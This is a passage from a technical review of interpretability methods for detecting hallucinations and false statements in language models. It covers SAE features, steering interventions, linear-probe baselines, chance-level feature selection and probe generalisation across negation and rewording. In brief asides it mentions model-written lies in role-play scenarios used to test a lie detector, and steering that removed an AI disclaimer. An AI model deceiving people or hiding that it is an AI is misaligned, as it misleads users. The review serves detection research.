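| Mistral 7B | 31.9% | 15.7% | 21.9% | 38% |

The researchers chose the features and steering strengths on the same questions that produced these figures, but the gains largely held on new questions. All 12 features they followed up raised accuracy on a separate test set. Steering with features that showed no trend mostly lowered accuracy.

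Dimakopoulos and colleagues interpret this as restored access to knowledge that the model still had. As evidence, they report that the copy trained on known facts had also correctly answered 72% to 87% of the questions whose answers steering corrected. But many of these questions ask for a country or a capital. For one Llama feature, which is active on names of cities and countries, more than half of the newly correct answers were to questions about which country something was created in. Steering might make the model name a common country more often, which would correct some wrong answers. Comparing steering with a baseline that always answers with the most frequent country would test this.

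The direction of steering also casts doubt on whether these features explain the forgetting. The best Llama feature became weaker as the share of unknown facts grew, yet weakening it further improved accuracy. The same was true of the best Mistral feature. If fine-tuning had done harm by weakening these features, strengthening them should have helped. The successful interventions were also 1.9 to 4.1 times as large as the overall shift that fine-tuning had caused at that layer. The interventions show that these directions can affect accuracy, but Dimakopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that they do not establish that the directions are the mechanism of forgetting.

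MoRFI therefore chooses features for steering, and the study does not measure how well those features detect individual errors. A feature's average value can change between copies of a model even if the feature has the same value on right and wrong answers within each copy.

### Rewording questions and tracking competing features

*SAFE* (Abdaljalil, Pallucchini and colleagues, 2025) also detects hallucinations without SAE features. It samples ten answers to a question and uses an existing method to measure how much they disagree. If they disagree too much, SAFE uses descriptions of the active features to add advice to the question, such as to ignore references to open source projects. With one of the detection methods, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 31.6% to 41.0%, a relative gain that the paper reports as a 29% improvement. With the same method, Gemma 2 9B gained less than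 two percentage points on each of the four datasets. Answers can also agree more and still be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, Gemma first described enChIP as a machine learning platform, then, after SAFE reworded the question, as a technology that uses microfluidic chips. The disagreement score fell by half, but both descriptions are wrong, because enChIP is a technique for isolating a chosen stretch of DNA together with the molecules bound to it.

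*Ghost Tracks* (2026) follows features from layer to layer. In correct outputs, one feature tended to dominate, while in hallucinations several competed and none clearly dominated. A detector based on this competition had an AUROC of 0.90 on HaluEval's questions with Phi-2, but only 0.72 with GPT-2 Medium and 0.65 with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The study describes its evidence as correlational. On HaluEval's prepared answers, the length cutoff described earlier would have an AUROC of about 0.93, so any detector tested on them needs to be compared with that cutoff.

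### What each system counts as a hallucination

These systems define success differently. For example, suppose a supplied document wrongly says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the reference answer is Canberra, and the model answers "Sydney" every time.

| System | What it treats as a hallucination | Verdict on "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| HalluSAE | an answer that its judges marked wrong | probably a hallucination, though the judge's two sources conflict |
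| RAGLens | an answer that the supplied text does not support | not a hallucination |
| MoRFI | any answer that does not match the reference | a hallucination |
| SAFE | answers that disagree with one another | not flagged |
| *Ghost Tracks* | an answer that is factually incorrect | a hallucination |

HalluSAE's 0.93 and RAGLens's 0.84 therefore measure success at different tasks, so the higher score does not mean HalluSAE is the better detector. A fair comparison would require training both detectors on the same answers with the same labels, including some answers that are true but unsupported and some that are supported but false.

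## Testing features against simpler detectors, format effects and interventions

Chen and colleagues picked HalluSAE's 100 features from about 1.7 million candidates. In a pool that large, some features match the labels by luck, and others match because of how the researchers wrote the questions. Before accepting that a feature detects hallucinations, a reader should check that it works on new data, that it beats a linear probe, and that it doesn't merely track the format of the prompt. Researchers who claim that a feature causes hallucinations also have to change its activation and see how the model's answers change.

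### The best of 131,072 random features

Suppose an SAE has 131,072 features, and none of them has anything to do with whether an answer is right. Their AUROCs will still scatter around 0.5 by chance. With n correct and n wrong answers, the standard deviation of that scatter is

σ = √((2n + 1) / (12n²))

which is 0.058 for n = 50 and 0.013 for n = 1,000. A random feature lands more than 4.4 standard deviations above 0.5 about 5.4 times in a million. Among 131,072 independent features, the expected number that do so is

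131,072 × 0.0000054 ≈ 0.7

so the best feature has about an even chance of passing that point. For n = 50, the point is 0.5 + 4.4 × 0.058 ≈ 0.755. The true figure is nearer 0.75, because extreme AUROCs are slightly rarer in small samples than the normal curve implies.

| Correct and wrong answers, each | Standard deviation | Best of 131,072 features | Best of 1.7 million features |
|---|---|---|---|
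| 50 | 0.058 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 0.029 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Searching 13 times as many features raises the best AUROC expected by chance only slightly, whereas collecting more answers lowers it a great deal. Real features are not independent, and many are active on so few answers that their AUROC stays close to 0.5. But even if the 131,072 features were equivalent to only 10,000 independent ones, the best would reach about 0.72 by chance on 50 answers of each kind.

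The remedy is to choose the feature on one set of answers and measure it on another. A feature that scored highest only by luck will average 0.5 on the second set. About 95% of the time, it will score between 0.39 and 0.61 with 50 new answers of each kind, and between 0.475 and 0.525 with 1,000 of each. Ferrando and colleagues' uncertainty feature scored 0.73 on separate data. That score would be unremarkable for the best of 131,072 features if they had been chosen and measured on the same hundred answers. Scores on the second set are also inflated if researchers use it to choose between features. The best of 20 useless features, tested on 50 new answers of each kind, can be expected to score about 0.61.

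### Shuffled labels and random networks

Without correction, a 5% significance test on 131,072 useless features would pass about 6,550 of them. To measure the effect of chance directly, researchers who want a list of features rather than just one can shuffle the labels, recompute every feature's score, record the best, and repeat. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which works with DNA sequences, shuffles the labels of its held-out data 100,000 times and compares each feature with the best result from each shuffle. This accounts for any overlap between features, because shuffling the labels leaves the features unchanged. *VFUSE* (2026) scored 12,288 SAE features from protein models by AUROC and used a more lenient correction, which aims to keep false discoveries to about 5% of the features reported.

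Shuffling the labels doesn't expose artefacts, because artefacts really do predict the labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) instead proposes rerunning the whole analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. In the paper's example, a probe on a randomised BERT model could partly predict whether sentences from film reviews were positive. That network had learned nothing about films, but its activations still depended on which words the text contained. If a probe on a randomised model could pick out HaluEval's wrong answers, the signal would probably come from their length or wording.

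Researchers can also randomise the SAE itself. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with the encoder or decoder fixed at random values, or with decoder directions that could move only a limited way from a random start. These SAEs scored 0.69 on a probing benchmark, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones, and 0.87 compared with 0.90 on automated tests of how well a description fits a feature. The version with movable directions is only partly random. Each direction can turn by up to 37 degrees, so one that starts at right angles to a concept can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. Still, a good probing score and a plausible description are weak evidence that an SAE has learned the concepts the model uses.

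### Comparison with a linear probe

A feature that passes these checks may still be a worse detector than a linear probe on the raw activations, which is easier to build. Such a probe is hard to improve on for detecting hallucination. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared linear probes with small neural networks on 12 combinations of model and dataset, and their AUROCs never differed by more than 0.01.

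Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether one sentence follows from another. They used Gemma 2 9B for the main results and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. To build an SAE probe, they took the 16 or 128 features whose average activation at the last token differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them. The ordinary probes were five standard classifiers on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

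Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improves results. For each of 113 tasks, they picked the method that scored best on validation data and measured it on test data, with and without SAE probes among the options. Comparing the best of many SAE probes with one baseline would have favoured the SAEs through luck. An SAE probe scored best on validation data in 14 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. An extra option can lower the score because some methods do best on validation data by luck.

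They had expected SAE probes to overfit less when data was poor, so they cut the training set to as few as two examples, reduced one class to as little as 5% of the examples, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these tests. The probes also tended to do worse on unfamiliar data. For example, the AUROC of one feature for the phrase "living room" fell from 0.99 to 0.64 on French text.

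Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with a baseline that used only the last token. The SAE probes won 2.2% of the time when they also used only that token, and 19.6% when they took each feature's maximum over the whole text. When the baseline also pooled over tokens, using learned weights, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. Taking the maximum of each entry of the raw activations, as an earlier study had done for its baseline, worked poorly. RAGLens used the same pooling for SAE features and raw activations, so a probe with learned token weights might well have done better than either version. A post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, reports that the researchers repeatedly saw a promising gain from an SAE disappear once they found a strong baseline.

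In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported a similar result on a single task, detecting harmful requests. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on similar prompts and 0.999 on 3,850 prompts from other sources, many with new attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data well. About 20 features together could, but they generalized less well than the linear probe to the prompts from other sources. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap between the SAE features and the linear probe.

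Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstruction lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstruction instead of the original activations, its AUROC fell by 0.002 on similar prompts and 0.048 on the new ones. The team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority because of this result and failures elsewhere, though several of its members later released Gemma Scope 2.

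Neither study measured hallucination, and harmful intent may be an unusually easy target for a linear probe. Their standard of comparison still applies to hallucination features. An AUROC of 0.80 for a feature is encouraging if a linear probe on the same layer and tokens gets 0.78, but much less encouraging if the probe gets 0.90.

### Discovering a concept and detecting a known one

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that these studies tested SAEs on the wrong kind of task. In each one, the researchers chose a concept in advance and tested whether the SAE could detect it. A reconstruction can't contain more information than the activations it reconstructs, so the raw activations should be expected to do better. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. For example, an SAE can list the concepts that predict how many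 people click on a headline, whereas a linear probe returns a single direction without identifying the concepts that contribute to it.

Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, also argued in the comments on Smith and colleagues' post that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into meaningful parts might not yield better classifiers. Nothing guarantees that a rule based on a few concepts generalizes better than one based on many. Marks thought a fairer test would let people read the features' descriptions and remove the obviously irrelevant ones. A member of the team replied that a clear performance gap still counts against SAEs, since it suggests that they failed to find the right concept or that harmful intent is not a single concept for the model.

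SAEs do badly when the researcher already has labels and wants the most accurate detector, which is mostly the case in hallucination detection. But they can help show what a detector has learned, and two teams used them to find faults in their data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmless from harmful prompts detected question marks, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a punctuation feature separated ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT samples more often ended in a full stop. They then found the same fault without an SAE, by running a linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and reading where it scored highest. The SAE's advantage was convenience, since public SAE collections already come with feature descriptions.

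### Letters, templates, order and topic

Multiple-choice questions introduce artefacts that are harder to recognise than punctuation, because a feature may respond to the letter of the correct option or to the phrase that asks for the answer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested for these in October 2026 with the chat versions of Gemma 3 1B and 4B and the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, using two layers of each model. They converted eight datasets into questions with lettered options. Each question appeared in three templates, which differed in the style of the labels and the final phrase asking for the answer, and with its options in up to four orders. The model either gave only a letter, reasoned before giving one, or gave one and then explained it. This produced about 1.47 million prompts. They kept all versions of a question together in either the training data or the test data.

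To measure prediction, they trained logistic regressions on up to 1,000 features at a time, read at the last token of the prompt. The average AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones was 0.715, but it varied widely:

| Dataset | Options | Accuracy, Gemma 3 1B | Accuracy, Gemma 3 4B | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 2 | 88% | 91% | 0.865 |
| Med-HALT | 4 | 6% | 12% | 0.809 |
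| SciQ | 4 | 71% | 88% | 0.735 |
| TruthfulQA | 2 to 13 | 21% | 50% | 0.722 |
| MMLU | 4 | 42% | 60% | 0.665 |
| CommonSenseQA | 5 | 44% | 66% | 0.652 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | 4 | 45% | 50% | 0.642 |
| FEVER | 3 | 34% | 53% | 0.630 |

The accuracies are for letter-only answers, and the AUROCs are averages over both models and all three answer formats. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, both models scored far below the 25% expected from guessing. Something must have biased them towards wrong options, and features that tracked this bias would predict errors even if they carried no information about medicine.

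Features read only on the question predicted errors poorly, scoring 0.569. Their activations could not depend on the options, which came after the question. By contrast, Orgad and colleagues' probe on the question reached 0.76 on TriviaQA. Features read on the options scored 0.662.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues then gave every feature that was active on at least 20 prompts a score on each of four checks:

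| Check | What stays the same | What raises the feature's score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer letter | question and template | activation that depends on which letter is correct |
| Template | question and order of options | activation that depends on the template |
| Order | question and template | activation that changes when the options move |
| Topic and text | nothing | activation that follows the subject, the length or the wording |

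They converted each of the four scores to a percentile among the features in the same setting, and took the highest percentile as the feature's artefact risk. A feature failed if its risk was above 0.80.

This cutoff is relative, so some features will fail however clean the data is. If each feature's four percentiles were always equal, 20% of features would fail, and if the percentiles were independent, about 59% (1 − 0.8⁴) would. The share can't exceed 80% in any one setting, because each of the four checks puts only a fifth of the features above the cutoff.

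The checks can also reject a feature that does track errors. If a model picks A too often, it will be wrong more often when the correct answer is B, so a perfect error feature would be more active on those prompts and score badly on the letter check. If reordering the options changes the model's answer from right to wrong, the feature's activity should change too, and it would score badly on the order check. A failed check therefore means that the feature's activity varies with the format, but the feature may still carry information about errors.

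### An audit of HalluSAE's features

Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted Chen and colleagues' HalluSAE to the same questions. They used its contrastive attribution ranking to choose 100 features from their two layers, without repeating its search for the best layers, and trained its classifier to predict wrong answers. The average AUROC over 32 combinations of dataset, model and SAE size was 0.775, compared with 0.761 for classifiers that used 100 features drawn at random from those active on the data.

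The random features gave about 95% of the improvement over guessing. Information about errors seems to be spread over very many features, so almost any hundred can detect errors, and a good score is weak evidence about the particular features in the detector. The 0.775 is not directly comparable with the 0.715 above, which comes from one layer at a time and includes the answers with reasoning.

The classifiers gave a nonzero weight to 711 different features. Of these, 679 (95.5%) failed the artefact test in every setting in which the classifier used them. If each use of a feature is counted separately, 98.9% failed. Since at most 80% of all tested features can fail in one setting, HalluSAE's ranking must favour features tied to the format. This may be because contrastive attribution compares answer tokens, which are letters in these questions. The audit may therefore overstate the problem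 for HalluSAE's original use on free-form answers, which have no answer letters.

### Prediction, influence and repair

Even a clean feature with a high AUROC may play no part in causing errors. For example, a hypothetical feature that is active on questions about rare diseases, which the model often gets wrong, would predict errors. But if its direction has no effect on the scores of the answer options, changing it would change no answers. A feature can also influence answers without predicting errors. If a feature raises the score of option A by one point and is equally active on right and wrong answers, its AUROC is 0.5, but changing it would alter many answers.

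Strengthening the second feature flips the answer from B to A wherever B was ahead by less than a point. If A is correct in half of those cases, this breaks as many answers as it fixes, so the model becomes no more accurate. To fix errors reliably, a change has to favour the correct option whatever its letter, which requires information about which option is correct.

Claims that a feature predicts hallucination, influences the model's answers, or can be used to repair wrong answers need different evidence. An AUROC on new data supports prediction. A change in the scores of the answer options, compared with the change from a control intervention of similar size, supports influence. Testing repair requires counting both the wrong answers that become right and the right answers that become wrong.

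### When removing a feature misleads

A feature's influence can be tested by setting it to zero and measuring how much worse the model's predictions become. In many models, the features that seem most important on this test are accidents of training, which is why so few of them recur when training is repeated from another random start. In November 2026, Delisle and Tan traced this to *massive activations*, the very large values along a single direction described earlier.

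An SAE can rebuild this direction in many ways. Suppose the large value is (12, 0). One feature with direction (1, 0) and activation 12 reproduces it. So do two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) and activations of 10 each, because their second entries cancel:

10 × (0.6, 0.8) + 10 × (0.6, −0.8) = (12, 0)

Setting the first feature of the pair to zero leaves (6, −8). Half of the large value is gone, and an error of −8 appears in an entry that should be zero. The model's predictions get much worse, so the feature looks important, but the −8 is a by-product of how this SAE happened to split the representation between two features. In four models, Delisle and Tan found that errors like the −8 alone reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage from removing a top-ranked feature. TopK training doesn't favor the single feature, because it limits how many features are active but not how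 large they are. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on size for GPT-2, the share of top-50 features that recurred in another run rose from 6% to 95%.

For an existing SAE, Delisle and Tan suggest excluding from the ranking every feature that points noticeably towards the large direction. This removes 0.7% to 3.9% of the active features, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 then recur. The problem hardly affects detectors that choose features by how well they predict a label. When these detectors used 20 features, removing the large direction before training the SAE changed average accuracy on four tasks by less than one percentage point in every model.

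To control for the size of an intervention, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, compared feature directions with random directions that distorted the residual stream by the same amount. Suppressing three features together in Qwen3-1.7B turned 7 of 72 replies into sentences filled with placeholder words, while random directions did this in 6 of 2,400. The effect therefore depended on the directions and not just on the amount of distortion. Suppressing any one of the three features alone left ordinary tasks such as recipes intact.

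What a feature appears to do can also depend on the strength of the steering, so a test at only one strength can miss some effects. Moderately strengthening one feature for disclaimers about being an AI made Qwen drop the disclaimer and respond in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though many of those replies had begun to degenerate.

### Changing answers one feature at a time

Nourbakhsh and colleagues selected 55 features for intervention from 81,304 candidates. They first kept the 2,205 that passed the artefact test, stayed below a limit on how often they were active, and predicted errors in at least two datasets. From these, they took the 300 with the strongest evidence, then the 55 whose directions had the clearest link to the scores of the options. Of these 55, 26 still carried a warning for a milder artefact or an obvious link to format or meaning.

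They changed one feature at a time on up to ten test prompts where it was most active. They tested five changes on each prompt: setting the feature to zero, setting it to its average, and raising it by one, two or four standard deviations. Each time, they recorded the *margin*, which is the score of the correct letter minus that of the highest-scoring wrong letter. A margin below zero means a wrong answer. As controls, they made the same changes to randomly chosen active features.

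| Features changed | Where | Average size of the change in margin | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | question and options | 0.187 | 0.189% | 0.158% |
| Random | question and options | 0.146 | 0.058% | 0.089% |
| Selected | last token of the prompt | 0.154 | 0.159% | 0.723% |
| Random | last token of the prompt | 0.237 | 0.347% | 0.462% |
| Adapted HalluSAE | last token of the prompt | 1.760 | 0.332% | 0.420% |

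When the question and options were edited, the selected features moved the margin more than random ones did, by 0.041 (95% interval 0.014 to 0.067). This is modest evidence of influence. After Nourbakhsh and colleagues adjusted for the size of the edit and other differences, the gap fell to 0.021 and its interval included zero. The gap persisted only for edits to the options. At the last token, random features had the larger effect.

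HalluSAE's features moved the margin about ten times as much as the other features did, and on average they moved it towards the wrong answer. They corrected no more errors than random features. The comparison is uneven because the typical HalluSAE feature was active on 58% of prompts, while the typical selected or random feature was active on about 0.13%.

Repairs were very rare in all settings, and the models' confidence in their wrong answers explains much of this. In more than 90% of their errors, the models gave the wrong letter a probability of at least 0.70. The correct letter then has a probability of at most 0.30, so the margin is at most ln(0.30/0.70) ≈ −0.85. A typical shift of 0.19 toward the correct letter would still leave such an answer wrong.

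The rate of 0.189% is still about three times the 0.058% for random features, and the interval for the difference, 0.024 to 0.257 percentage points, excludes zero. But these percentages count every version of a change separately. The selected features' 35 corrections came from only 14 feature-prompt pairs, several of which succeeded in more than one version, while the random features' 8 corrections came from 8 pairs. Counted by pairs, the rates are roughly 0.38% and 0.29% of the initially wrong cases, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Success in several versions may indicate a more dependable effect, and the published interval accounts for repeats by resampling whole features, but 22 pairs are too few to support a firm conclusion.

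The same interventions on the question and options also turned 36 right answers wrong, one more than they corrected. Features that push towards a particular option, whether or not it is correct, would produce roughly this result. When the options moved or the template changed, the direction of a feature's effect was no more consistent than a random feature's. Raising a feature in three steps produced a steadily growing effect in only 52% of cases.

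Changing one feature at a time may miss errors that several features produce together. Suppressing Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's three features did little harm unless all three were suppressed at once, and other parts of a model often compensate when one is suppressed. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also studied only two small models, four layers and questions with fixed options. Their results count against correcting errors with single features in these models, but leave open whether changing several features together could work better.

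## How well truth directions carry over to new topics, wordings and kinds of truth

A feature that separates true statements about cities from false ones may fail on statements about animals, or on the same city statements with "not" added. Most research on this problem tests linear probes, rather than sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, on statements given to the model. The results still matter for features, because a feature's raw score, like a linear probe's, is a dot product between the residual stream and a fixed set of weights. If no single set of weights works on both cities and animals, no single feature will either. An SAE learns its weights without truth labels, but researchers use labels to pick a feature from it, and labels from a narrow set of statements can lead them to the wrong one.

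### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment on three late layers of LLaMA 30b, then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would be about 50% accurate. The ranges below cover the three layers.

| Training statements | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Companies | Negated companies |
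|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, from the other topics | 81–83% | 37–41% | 72–77% | 43–56% |
| Affirmative, from all topics, plus negated statements from the other set | – | 53–60% | – | 57–63% |

These probes were right less than half the time on negated facts, which is worse than guessing, so they must have learned something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. Familiar word pairings, such as "earth" with "sun", would fit this pattern. More training data helped only a little, even though the probes in the second row had been trained on the affirmative version of every negated test statement and on hundreds of negated statements about another topic.

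### One direction for truth and one that flips

Bürger and colleagues explain the failure with two directions. They approximate the activation a of a statement as

a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

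Suppose μ is zero, t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). A simple probe's direction is the average activation of the true training statements minus the average of the false ones. This direction points along (1, 2) if the probe is trained on affirmative statements alone, and along (1, 0) if it is trained on both affirmative and negated statements.

| Statement | Label | Activation | Score, affirmative training | Score, training on both |
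|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | false | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | true | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | false | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The first probe has an AUROC of 1 on affirmative statements and 0 on negated ones. An SAE feature with the same weights and a threshold of 2 would be active on both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". Someone who tested it only on affirmative statements might name it "true statements", but "names that belong together" would fit better.

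Whether such a probe fails depends on the lengths of the two directions. A probe trained on affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P, and a true negated statement lies at t_G − t_P, so its score is

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

In the example, the score is 1 − 4 = −3. If t_P were shorter than t_G, the score would be positive and the probe would classify negated statements correctly without having been trained on any.

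Bürger and colleagues estimated the two directions at layer 12 of the chat version of LLaMA3-8B, leaving one topic out of training and testing on it. The general direction classified both affirmative and negated statements well, while the polarity-sensitive one got nearly all negated statements wrong. Their full detector, TTPD, also adjusts for polarity and sentence length. TTPD and ordinary logistic regression trained on the same data both classified 94% of statements about the unseen topic correctly, so most of the benefit seems to come from including negated statements in training.

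TTPD had a clearer advantage on 104 replies that the model wrote in role-playing scenarios, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. It classified 95% of them correctly, compared with 79% for logistic regression. The sample is small, and one of the researchers decided which replies were lies.

TTPD averaged 75% and logistic regression 70% on "and" and "or" sentences, neither of which were in the training data. A detector that classified the first clause perfectly and ignored the second would score 75% to 79% on these sets, so TTPD and logistic regression may have picked up whether individual clauses were true but not whether the whole sentence was.

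Bürger and colleagues also removed both directions from the activations and trained a new probe on the city statements, which could still separate true from false. The model therefore has other signals that predict truth within that topic, and a search for SAE features that uses only city statements could easily return one of them.

### What the wording alone predicts

A probe can also carry over to new data because both datasets share a pattern in their wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks for this by training a classifier on short sequences of words, with no access to the model, and testing it on the same new dataset as the probe. When the classifier learned from affirmative and negated city statements, it scored 50% on negated translations, which is no better than guessing. Marks and Tegmark's probes had scored 96% with LLaMA-2-13B and 99% with the 70B model, so wording can't explain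 their result.

On number comparisons, however, a classifier given only the words and trained on "larger than" sentences scored 0% on "smaller than" sentences. It can learn which numbers make a sentence true in each position, and "smaller than" reverses all of these labels. Marks and Tegmark's probe scored 7% with the 13B model and 55% with the 70B model. The 13B probe behaved almost exactly like the word-only classifier, so it probably detected whether the first number was larger, regardless of the wording.

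### Depth in the model and model size

The balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on affirmative city statements at each of the 32 layers of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. By layer 4, the probes separated these statements almost perfectly. But on the negated versions, their AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. They ranked the negated statements correctly only in the middle layers.

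They also measured how much of the truth-related variation each of Bürger and colleagues' directions explained:

| Layer | Polarity-sensitive direction | General direction | Probe trained on affirmative statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 38% | about 10% | ranks negated statements backwards |
| 12 | about 33% | about 33% | in transition |
| Middle layers | shrinking | dominant | ranks negated statements correctly |

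If the two directions are nearly perpendicular, these shares are roughly proportional to their squared lengths, so the formula above predicts the same pattern. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing. Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 because true and false statements were furthest apart there relative to the spread within each group. This is a sensible way to find a strong signal, but it does not find the layer where the signal carries over best. Researchers choosing an SAE have the same problem, because a feature from layer 7 could classify affirmative statements perfectly and get negated ones backwards.

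Model size also affects how well truth directions carry over. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four types of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. They used Bürger and colleagues' six topics and counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model | Topics on which the probes succeeded |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
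| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, chat | 6 of 6 |

The type of probe made little difference from the 13B chat model onward, so Bao and colleagues attribute Levinstein and Herrmann's failure to the model rather than the probe. However, an AUROC just above 0.5 is a weak standard, and the result for Llama 3.1 8B may partly reflect the choice of layer. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 for the base model and layer 13 for the chat model, close to where the two directions are equally strong. Probes on a later layer might have succeeded on all six topics. But depth alone can't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because the three layers they tested were all near the end of LLaMA 30b's 60 layers. LLaMA 30b is also an older model, so Bao and colleagues' explanation fits it better than it fits Llama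 3.1 8B.

A control experiment supports the view that training creates the truth signal. When Bao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B random weights, probes on statements about animals had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

### From single facts to counting and arithmetic

Most statement sets test facts that a model can simply recall. Poulis and colleagues built harder tasks from the same knowledge of cities, so that a failure would be less likely to reflect missing knowledge:

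| Group | What the model must do to judge the statement |
|---|---|
| Recall | place one city in a country; do the same with "not"; do it for two cities joined by "and" |
| Counting | check how many of two cities are in a country; of five cities; or check counts for two countries among six cities |
| Arithmetic | check an equation with one, two or three operations |

Counting over two cities turned out to behave like recall, probably because the model can compare the two cities directly. Performance within a task began to fall with lists of three. For the longer lists and for arithmetic, the signal also appeared in later layers than it did for recall. At layer 25, the AUROCs without any instruction to the model included:

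| Training task | Test task | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Counting over five cities | the same | 0.82 |
| Counting over two cities | counting over five | 0.57 |
| One arithmetic operation | the three recall tasks | 0.96 on average |
| Two arithmetic operations | three operations | below 0.65 |

The third row is good evidence that simple facts and simple sums share a signal, because equations and sentences about cities have almost no words in common. That signal does not extend to harder tasks in either group.

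Poulis and colleagues argue that the model's ability can't be the problem on the five-city task, since a probe trained on that task reached 0.82. But the probe could reach that score without the model having counted, because a rough impression of how many German cities are in the list would often be enough to reject a wrong number. If the model never worked out the exact count, its activations don't encode whether the stated number is exactly right, and another probe couldn't detect it. Comparing the probe with the model's own answers would help settle this, but Poulis and colleagues leave that for later work. They also note that the harder statements are longer, which could affect the probes independently of difficulty.

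Instructions also change the results. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the best direction for the recall tasks became almost perpendicular to the original one. Probes trained without the question sometimes did much worse on statements that included it, especially on recall and counting. But probes often did better when both training and testing used an instruction. For probes trained on one arithmetic operation and tested on the recall tasks, the average AUROC rose from 0.96 to 1.0. For probes trained on two operations, it rose from a weak score to 0.96.

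Adding a prefix of random words had little effect on where in the model the signal appeared, so the extra length was not responsible. A neutral instruction to read the sentence shifted the directions but did not improve transfer in the same way. The benefit also differed between model families, and in the Gemma models it was largest for probes trained on counting and tested on recall. A researcher who picks a feature using bare statements should therefore test it again with the prompt the model will receive in use.

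### Typos, odd word order and translation

When a probe fails on reworded statements, either the probe has learned the wrong direction or the model no longer separates true from false. Haller and colleagues tested the second possibility by training a new probe on each reworded version of a dataset. They added typos and stray punctuation, negated the statements, rearranged them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They used average perplexity to measure how unfamiliar each version was.

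On the original True-False statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs of at least 0.96. Typos, punctuation changes and Yoda's word order lowered the scores roughly in line with how much they raised perplexity. Translation lowered the scores more, though it barely changed perplexity. Rewording lowered the scores even for exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their normal form.

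Negation barely reduced the accuracy of a neural-network probe trained on negated statements. The model's activations therefore still contained information about whether those statements were true, which suggests that Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed because they had learned the wrong direction.

Haller and colleagues conclude that models learn brittle knowledge tied to familiar phrasing. But some of the decline may come from wrong labels, which are probably more common in the altered sets than in the originals, because a typo in a chemical symbol can make a true statement false and machine translation can introduce errors. The neural-network probe's performance fell the most on the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, yet when the researchers asked the models directly whether each statement was true, larger models were slightly less affected. The probe's larger decline may therefore reflect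 overfitting rather than more brittle knowledge, since the 70B model's activations have twice as many entries as the 8B model's, which gives its probe more weights to fit.

### From statements to answers and documents

Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on simple statements also worked on quite different material. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probes separated right from wrong answers to MMLU exam questions and TriviaQA questions. They did better when the prompt included worked examples, and it made almost no difference if some of those examples were wrong. On MMLU, the probes trained on statements tended to beat probes trained on MMLU itself. Clean statements may train a probe better than messier data from the task where it will be used.

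The probes also worked when a supplied passage contained the relevant information, so they seem to respond partly to whether the text supports an answer. This makes them useful in more settings but harder to interpret as detectors of truth about the world.

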